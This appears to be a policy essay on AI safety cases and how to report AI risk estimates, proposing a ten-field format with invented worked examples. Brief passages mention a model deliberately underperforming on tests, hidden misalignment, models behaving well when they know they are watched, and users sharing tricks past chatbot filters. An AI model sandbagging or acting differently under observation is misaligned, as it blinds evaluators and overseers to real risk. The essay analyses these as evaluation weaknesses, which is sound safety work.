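3. For familiar attacks, the developer lists the easiest ways to do harm. One is that someone who isn't a security expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
4. Testers can't try this on a real power grid, so they substitute "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text.
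5. With the model's help, the non-expert still doesn't score as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity.

The test scores support the last claim, but they are evidence about real attacks only if the puzzles resemble real attacks and the testers got the model to do its best. So the developer has to support those claims too, for instance with expert opinion and independent reviews. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the developer promises to watch for them, revise the case and take the model offline if necessary.

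Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. Testers under commercial pressure may pick puzzles that the model is bad at. A model could deliberately underperform. When a dangerous new attack appears, the company may be reluctant to shut down a product that earns money.

The researchers deliberately put no number on the word "unacceptable" at the top of the template, because a number would imply more rigour than the field has reached. They also acknowledge that the template treats every claim as either true or false, as if a supported claim were 100 percent certain.

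The template dates from 2024, when developers mostly defended their models by showing that they weren't capable enough to be dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI could no longer say that about Astra's cyber abilities. Safety arguments for such models have to rely more on safeguards, but doubt accumulates in these arguments in the same way.

### How doubt passes through the argument

Suppose a safety case needs three claims to be true: the puzzles resemble real attacks, the testers drew out the model's full ability, and nobody has overlooked an easier way to do harm. The developer is 90 percent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three hold is

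> 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73 percent. The conclusion may still read simply "safe".

The remaining 27 percent is the chance that the argument is flawed, which is very different from the chance of a disaster. If the puzzles turn out to be unrealistic, the model may be harmless anyway. But the flaw does matter. Suppose the argument concludes that the chance of a major attack is no more than 0.1 percent, and that the chance would be 2 percent if the argument is wrong. The overall chance could then be as high as

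> 0.73 × 0.1% + 0.27 × 2% = 0.61%

which is six times the figure in the conclusion. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the safety case is mistaken, and a reader who sees only "0.1 percent" will miss it.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) separates confidence in a safety case's argument from any probability stated in its claim, much as intelligence agencies separate confidence from likelihood. A developer can have low confidence in a strong claim, such as "no cyber risk", and higher confidence in a weaker one, such as "at most a 1 percent chance of losses above $1 billion".

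The researchers then tried to quantify a small part of Goemans and colleagues' template, the claim that the company could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires three steps to work in time. For each step, they invented one figure for how strongly the evidence supports it and another for whether that evidence can be trusted.

| Part of the argument | Support from the evidence | Trust in the evidence | Product |
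|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within 1 day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Staff revise the safety case within 5 days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The company takes the model offline within 1 day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| The three steps are enough | | | 80% |
| All of them together | | | 17% |

Each of the seven invented figures is at least 60 percent, but the combined confidence is only 17 percent. To reach 95 percent for this fragment, the company would need about 99.3 percent confidence in every part, since 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. A full safety case has many more parts, and 95 percent may be too low where a mistake could be catastrophic.

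Multiplying is correct only if the claims are independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that theirs aren't, because the same team and budget may support all three steps. They also use a more cautious method that adds up the doubts. Three claims at 90 percent have 10 points of doubt each, which leaves at least 70 percent confidence that all three are true, however the claims are linked. If the same event would defeat all three, the doubts overlap completely and that confidence is 90 percent. The combined figure is therefore between 70 and 90 percent, and about 73 percent if the claims are independent.

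### The case against multiplying

Multiplying the probabilities of a safety case's claims can make a more careful case look worse. Suppose a developer notices that the three-claim case relies on an unstated assumption, that attackers have no better tools than the testers, and adds it as a fourth claim at 95 percent. The product drops from 73 to 69 percent. The new version is the better safety case because it states a doubt that already applied to the old one, but anyone comparing only the two figures would prefer the old one.

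False comfort is more likely when several arguments support the same claim and any one of them would be enough. If two independent arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 1 percent chance that both are wrong. If they share a weakness, that chance may be close to 10 percent. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has this structure. It calls severe hidden misalignment throughout its models "very unlikely" and supports this with four weaker claims, each rated "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they rest on separate evidence. Four independent findings that each halved the odds of misalignment would together cut them to a sixteenth. But the report also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaves well because it knows it is being watched could invalidate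 several of the findings at once.

The starting figures are also a problem. Barrett and colleagues had no experts available to supply them, so they used language models instead, in a Delphi process like the one behind the 2025 expert survey. They value this method partly because other people can repeat it. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and the models could share a bias that human experts from different fields would not.

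Barrett and colleagues took their method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two software safety specialists who warn against relying on the final percentage. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the method mainly for comparisons, and Barrett and colleagues agree after trying it. In the seven-day example, past attacks that went unnoticed for weeks cast doubt on the monitoring, and commercial pressure casts doubt on the shutdown. Removing the doubt about monitoring would raise the company's confidence in the whole fragment from 17 to 25 percent, while removing the doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 20 percent. These figures are invented, but a safety team could use a calculation like this to decide which problem to work on first, even if it distrusted the totals.

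The objection to numbers is therefore strongest when a company publishes the total as if it were a measurement. It is a weak reason to publish only the word "safe", which implies 100 percent confidence that nobody involved has.

Barrett and colleagues think executives who approve releases should see a diagram that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among outside reviewers and the numerical confidence. In their example the numerical confidence is low, which they expect would rightly lead an executive to ask questions. They also want "unacceptable" defined, for instance as more than a given chance of losses above a given sum.

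Barrett and colleagues' preference for pictures needs checking, because people in Joslyn and Savelli's temperature experiments misread drawn ranges far more often than plain sentences. Barrett and colleagues also advise stating the chance of harm rather than the chance of safety, because the reassuring version may encourage people to take risks. This wording would make executives more cautious without giving them any new information. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing such displays in randomised trials with the people who will use them, but they did not test their own.

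## A reporting format for AI risk assessments and safety cases

Barrett and colleagues designed their diagram for executives, who can ask the safety team what it means. Ministers, journalists and voters usually get one sentence, such as "the risk of serious misuse is very low". A reporting format should make that sentence hard to misread and list the details in a fixed order for anyone who wants to check them. Nobody seems to have tested such a format on AI risk. The closest evidence comes from weather forecasting, where researchers have tried many ways of telling the public how likely an event is.

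### What the weather studies found

*Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reviews 327 studies of how people respond to probabilities, to advise American weather forecasters. People who got a simple probability nearly always decided better, trusted the forecast more or understood it better than people who got a definite prediction. These findings suggest that the fear of confusing people with a probability, which leads some forecasters to prefer a definite prediction, is misplaced.

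The researchers cite only 15 of the 327 studies for this finding, and Susan Joslyn, who ran the road-salting experiments, is an author of at least eight of them. Still, they rated this part of the evidence most highly. Two of them graded every study on whether its result would hold for the general population, whether it showed cause and effect, and how closely its subject resembled weather. Studies of probability words scored poorly on all three. Studies of numbers were better at showing cause and effect, but their participants rarely represented the American public.

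Ripberger and colleagues advise forecasters to put a numerical probability next to the word, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% to 30% chance) this evening". If understanding matters most, the number should come first or appear without the word.

The review found that neither percentages nor frequencies such as "1 in 10" were consistently better. It recommends percentages where possible, though people often misread them for rare events. Pregnant women thought a risk was higher when it was written as "1 in X" than when it was written as a number out of a larger group, although they understood both equally well. Among frequency formats, the review still prefers "1 in X". That may suit a forecaster who wants people to take shelter, but an AI risk assessment shouldn't make a risk look larger than it is, so a format like "6 in 1,000" seems better there.

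Pictures can help readers, particularly those who struggle with numbers. The icon array, a grid of small symbols in which the coloured ones stand for the people affected, has the strongest evidence behind it. Bar charts often mislead. The researchers found it hard to draw general lessons about pictures, because most studies test one design for one kind of risk.

They also advise forecasters to state the reference class. In their example, the forecaster gives a 2 percent chance of tornadoes and explains that a tornado will strike within 25 miles of the reader on 1 in 50 such days.

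*Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, the 2022 journal version of the review, covers the same number of studies and reaches the same main conclusions, that average people can use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that they generally make better decisions with them. Mylne's *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (2023), a review for the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, adds British research and reaches similar conclusions. The Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* announces a later peer-reviewed paper by Mylne, which again concludes that public understanding should not be a barrier to using probabilities in forecasts.

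### The ice-cream seller

*The Met Office Weather Game* (Stephens, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2019) analysed the largest British test, an online game run by the Met Office. The 8,220 players advised an ice-cream seller over four fictional weeks. Each week they saw a rain forecast for four shifts, picked the three shifts when rain was least likely, and estimated the chance of rain in each. The game randomly assigned each player one of nine forecast formats, from a weather symbol alone to a symbol with a percentage.

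Some players saw a rating of low (0 to 20 percent), medium (30 to 60) or high (70 to 100) instead of a percentage. One week, the best choice depended on telling a 40 percent shift from a 50 percent one, and both were rated "medium". More than 80 percent of the players without numbers still chose correctly, probably because the weather was visibly turning wet. In another week, when the pattern gave no such clue, players with percentages did clearly better, and players with ratings did about as well as those who saw only the symbol. The extra information did no harm when a forecast without numbers was enough to choose correctly.

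The players also confused severity with likelihood. They tended to think heavy showers with a 70 percent chance were more likely than drizzle with a 90 percent chance, and giving the percentages did not entirely prevent this. The effect could be stronger for AI catastrophe, which is about as severe as an event can be. Ripberger and colleagues list among the top research priorities how people mix probability with severity when events are rare and very harmful.

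The game is limited evidence because its players were volunteers, older and better educated than internet users in general, and about 15 percent of them seem to have read the rain question backwards.

Mylne describes another experiment, by Mu and colleagues, on Britain's colour-coded storm warnings. Participants made better decisions when they saw how likely and how severe the storm was than when they saw only the colour. But even those who had the details relied more on the colour. Readers could likewise give more weight to a company's "very low" or "pass" than to the figures next to it.

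### The ten fields

The table lists what each field should contain and how well supported each recommendation is. "Experimental" means researchers have compared readers who did and didn't get that kind of information, though never about AI. "Analogical" means findings or practice in another field suggest it would help, and "reasoned" means there is only an argument for it.

| Field | What to write | Support |
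|---|---|---|
| Event | an outcome that an outsider could check | analogical |
| Reference class and time span | which users or places count, and the dates | experimental, mixed |
| Conditions | the safeguards and kind of use assumed | reasoned |
| Number and word | a rounded percentage first, then a word from a named scale | experimental, strong for the number |
| Range | a lower and an upper figure, and what they stand for | experimental, mixed |
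| Confidence and basis | a sentence on what the evidence is and what is missing | experimental |
| Judgement and dissent | who made the estimate, and who disagrees and why | reasoned for the name; one experiment for the dissent |
| Comparison | a familiar chance of about the same size | experimental, conflicting |
| What would change it | findings that would move the number, and how far | one experiment |
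| Scoring | the date, the judge and the rule | analogical |

The event comes first because people most often misunderstand it. Peachey, Schultz and colleagues found in *How Forecasts Expressing Uncertainty are Perceived by UK Students* that students who misunderstood a rain forecast didn't know what the percentage referred to. Ripberger and colleagues think that stating the reference class helps, but in Juanchich and Sirota's two 2016 studies it helped only when the forecast also made the area clear. The format therefore includes both the reference class and the area.

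End dates can mislead readers too. Two studies in the American review found that people think an event is more likely near the end of the forecast period, even if the forecast doesn't suggest this. A reader who sees "by 2036" may assume the risk is highest around 2035. An assessor who thinks the risk is about the same every year should say so.

The conditions are worth stating because they can change the figure greatly, as they did for the Delphi panel, but nobody has tested whether readers notice them.

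In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, the clearest guide on this point, giving a number greatly improved understanding, and adding a word beside it made no difference. Ripberger and colleagues still recommend using both, because people tend to prefer a mixture and less numerate readers pay more attention to the words. Wording and precision also matter. Mylne reports that "probability" puts off some people who are comfortable with "chance", and that a figure like 73 percent seemed too precise to some of the people the Met Office consulted.

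A review of climate research, *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings*, found that users understood information better when ranges had both a lower and an upper bound and when writers explained why the information was uncertain. Almost twice as many of Peachey's students liked a temperature forecast that gave a reason, an approaching cold front, as liked the same forecast without one.

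The Met Office's British users had trouble with the word "confidence", so a sentence describing the evidence is better than a confidence grade. This fits Duke's finding that readers responded properly to low confidence once they knew where the uncertainty came from. The description of the evidence needs to be specific, because Ripberger and colleagues warn that general disclaimers, such as "it is impossible to ever know for sure", can undermine trust.

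Friedman and Zeckhauser's study at the National War College is the only experimental evidence for two of the fields. The officials who took part responded sensibly to disagreement among analysts and to the prospect that more investigation would change the assessment. When an estimate changes, the new report should include the old figure and the reason for the change. People worry more about a "moderate" risk that used to be "low" than about one that used to be "high".

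Evidence on whether comparisons help readers understand risk is mixed. Some readers need a comparison to make sense of a very small risk, but Barilli and colleagues found in 2010 that verbal analogies could lead people to underestimate risks. Comparisons to a familiar danger, such as driving, also evoke feelings about its benefits and who is in control. Comparisons to coin tosses avoid that problem but are less engaging.

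Scoring has worked well in forecasting tournaments, but whether a promise to score an estimate makes readers understand it better is unknown.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot and writes that "the risk of serious misuse is very low". Its assessors first choose an event: in 2027, someone kills at least ten people in an attack after getting help from the chatbot that its filters should have blocked. They then make three estimates. All figures in this example are invented.

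1. About 40 people will ask the chatbot for help with such an attack during the year.
2. The filters will fail for 1 in 100 of them, which is the rate the company's testers measured.
3. Of those who get help, 1 in 20 will succeed.

Each of the 40 therefore has a 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 chance of getting help and succeeding. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack is

> 1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁴⁰ = 0.02

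The company could now report a 2 percent chance "provided the filters work as well as they did in testing". That would be accurate and misleading, because people find tricks for getting past filters and share them online. The assessors think there is a 25 percent chance that such a trick spreads and works for 1 would-be attacker in 10. In that case the chance of an attack would be 18 percent. Putting the two cases together gives

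> 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 18% = 6%

This is three times the original figure. The conditions field should therefore contain only choices about the system, such as keeping the filters on. The number should account for anything that might go wrong during the year.

The weakest estimate is the number of would-be attackers. The same calculation gives about 2 percent with 10 of them and about 14 percent with 100. The term "very unlikely" comes from the IPCC's scale, where it covers 0 to 10 percent.

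| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Someone kills at least ten people in an attack, after getting help from the chatbot that its filters should have blocked |
| Reference class and time span | At least one such attack by any user, anywhere, in 2027 |
| Conditions | The company keeps the filters on for all users and doesn't publish the model |
| Number and word | 6 percent, very unlikely (IPCC scale) |
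| Range | 2 to 14 percent, assuming between 10 and 100 would-be attackers |
| Confidence and basis | Weak evidence. Testers measured how often the filters fail, but the other figures are guesses |
| Judgement and dissent | Five company assessors. An outside reviewer estimates 12 percent, because she thinks a trick for beating the filters will probably spread |
| Comparison | About as likely as four heads in a row |
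| What would change it | If a trick that works one time in ten spreads, the figure rises to 18 percent |
| Scoring | The outside auditor checks in March 2028 and publishes a Brier score for all of the company's estimates for the year |

For a minister, the company could condense this into one sentence:

> We estimate a 6 percent chance (range 2 to 14) that our chatbot will help someone kill ten or more people in 2027, even with its filters on; an outside reviewer estimates 12 percent.

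A headline has room for less, but can still keep the number, the time span and the event:

> AI firm sees 6% chance its chatbot helps someone kill ten or more in 2027

The headline uses "helps" because "could help" would make the claim vague, as "could kill all humans" did in September 2026. Ripberger and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who were asked what "can" happen thought of the most extreme possibilities.

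Many readers would be surprised that "very low" meant a 6 percent chance of a mass killing. Some would want the company to delay the release, and others would accept the risk for the chatbot's benefits, but they would be arguing about the same claim.

### The top claim of a safety case

In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It gives no number or date, and a reader can't tell what level of risk the company considers unacceptable. The invented safety case with three 90 percent claims can supply the missing figures. Its overall chance of a major attack was about 0.6 percent. Suppose the company had set its limit at 1 percent before the assessment.

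| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage, and the attacker could not have managed it without the model |
| Reference class and time span | At least one such attack worldwide in the first year after release |
| Conditions | The company monitors use of the model and can take it offline |
| Number and word | 0.6 percent (6 in 1,000), exceptionally unlikely (IPCC scale) |
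| Range | 0.1 percent if the argument is sound, 2 percent if it is flawed |
| Confidence and basis | 73 percent confidence that the argument is sound. It relies on practice puzzles, and nobody can test for attacks that don't exist yet |
| Judgement and dissent | The company's safety team. The auditor doubts that the puzzles resemble real attacks |
| Comparison | Slightly less likely than seven heads in a row |
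| What would change it | If attackers use the model more successfully than the puzzles suggested, the figure rises to 2 percent |
| Scoring | The auditor checks one year after release, along with the company's other estimates |

The minister's sentence could read:

> We estimate a 0.6 percent chance that this model will enable a billion-dollar cyberattack in its first year. That is below our 1 percent limit, but we estimate a 2 percent chance if our safety case is flawed.

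And the headline:

> AI firm puts chance of new model enabling billion-dollar cyberattack in first year at 0.6%

The model passes, but the minister can now see that a flaw in the argument would mean a risk twice the limit.

### Ways the format could fail

People may invent a number because the form has a space for one. The 25 percent chance that a trick spreads is a guess, and if the assessors had guessed 10 percent, the total would have been about 4 percent instead of 6. A company should be free to leave the number out and write, as Sherman Kent advised, that the event is possible but it can't estimate the odds. Some companies would use that option to avoid giving any figure, so an auditor would have to ask why they had still judged the risk acceptable. When a company does guess, the form at least shows outsiders which figure to challenge, as the reviewer in the example did.

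Journalists will quote figures without their ranges. Of the ten retellings of Evan Hubinger's estimate compared earlier, only two kept the figure, the time span and the attribution to him, although his whole claim was one short sentence. The best defence is probably to write the short version for journalists, so that copying it is less work than paraphrasing it. Some will still shorten it to "6% chance of AI attack". The first figure the company prints should therefore be the assessors' central estimate, because it may be the only one people see.

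Low risk estimates help a company sell its product, and a company can lower an estimate without lying by defining the event more narrowly. If the chatbot company counted only attacks that killed at least a hundred people, its estimate would fall even though the chatbot hadn't changed. Regulators or auditors should therefore choose the events and use the same ones for every company. Scoring the estimates against what happens can also help if the list includes smaller, more frequent incidents. Suppose a company gives a 2 percent chance to each of 20 unrelated incidents, and three of them happen within the year. If its estimates were right, there was less than a 1 percent chance of three or more. Such a record can show that a company's estimates are habitually too low, although it can't directly test the estimate for an extremely rare catastrophe.

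Many people won't read ten fields. About half of the participants in Wintle and colleagues' experiment never opened the link or note that explained the probability words. People the Met Office interviewed liked the idea of clicking for more detail, but they might not do it in practice. The one-sentence version therefore has to be complete enough to use alone. The full form is for auditors, specialist reporters and legislators' staff, and perhaps only a few of them will read it.

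### Testing it on staff and journalists

Organisations often adopt ways of communicating risk without checking whether they work. Craig (2025) notes in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* that researchers seldom systematically assess the innovative methods that climate services use. Testing the reporting format in an experiment would be fairly cheap.

Journalists and legislators' staff would each read a short memo about an invented AI model. A third of each group, chosen at random, would get the sentence "the risk of serious misuse is very low", a third would get the one-sentence version with the number, and a third would get the version with the number plus the full form. Staff would then write a two-sentence briefing for their boss, and journalists would write a headline and an opening paragraph. Coders who didn't know which memo each person had read would check whether the writing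 still included the number, the time span, the event and the source of the estimate.

Everyone would also say what chance the company had given and, separately, what they themselves thought the chance was. A reader who answers 6 percent and then 30 percent has understood the company's estimate but disagrees with it. A reader who says that the company expects an attack has misread the estimate. Asking again a week later would show how much people remembered beyond "some risk".

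A further task could copy the most useful feature of the Weather Game, which is that people can answer its questions reliably only with the numbers. Participants would choose which of two models to audit, with a budget for only one. One model has a 6 percent chance of enabling a deadly attack and the other has a 0.6 percent chance, but the memo without numbers calls both risks "very low". People who saw only that memo should do no better than chance at picking the riskier model.

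The experiment doesn't need to be enormous. Suppose that 40 percent of one group and 60 percent of another get the event and the time span right. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, each group needs about

> 7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² = 94 people

Three versions and two professions make six groups, or about 570 people. Detecting smaller differences would require far more people, and congressional staff are harder to recruit than students. The researchers should announce beforehand what results would count against the format. If the full form added nothing to the one-sentence version, companies could reserve the full form for auditors. If people who saw the number were more likely to say that an attack will happen, the sentence would need rewriting.

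The study still couldn't show what a legislator does with an estimate when lobbyists are calling and a vote is close.

### Who could adopt it

The format would fit into standards that six American companies must soon write. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed that each would hire an external auditor and publish a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

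The accord is voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline. But a standard for a safety control has to address how much risk remains once the control is working. A company could require every report to its board to give the event, the period and the remaining chance, or to state that the company can't estimate the chance. The auditor could then add its own estimate beside the company's. The White House task force behind the accord has also told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the task force published those reports, outsiders could use them to check how accurate the estimates were.

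The EU's AI Office could ask signatories of the code of practice to give numbers where the code now lets them estimate risks in words. Without waiting for a regulator, Anthropic and METR could each add a number to the "very low but not negligible" risk that both assigned to Claude Opus 4.6.

A proper test of the format can't be finished by the end of January. Until one is done, companies could state each risk as a rounded number in the sentence itself, together with the event and the dates the estimate covers. These parts of the format are the easiest to adopt and have the most support from the weather and intelligence studies.
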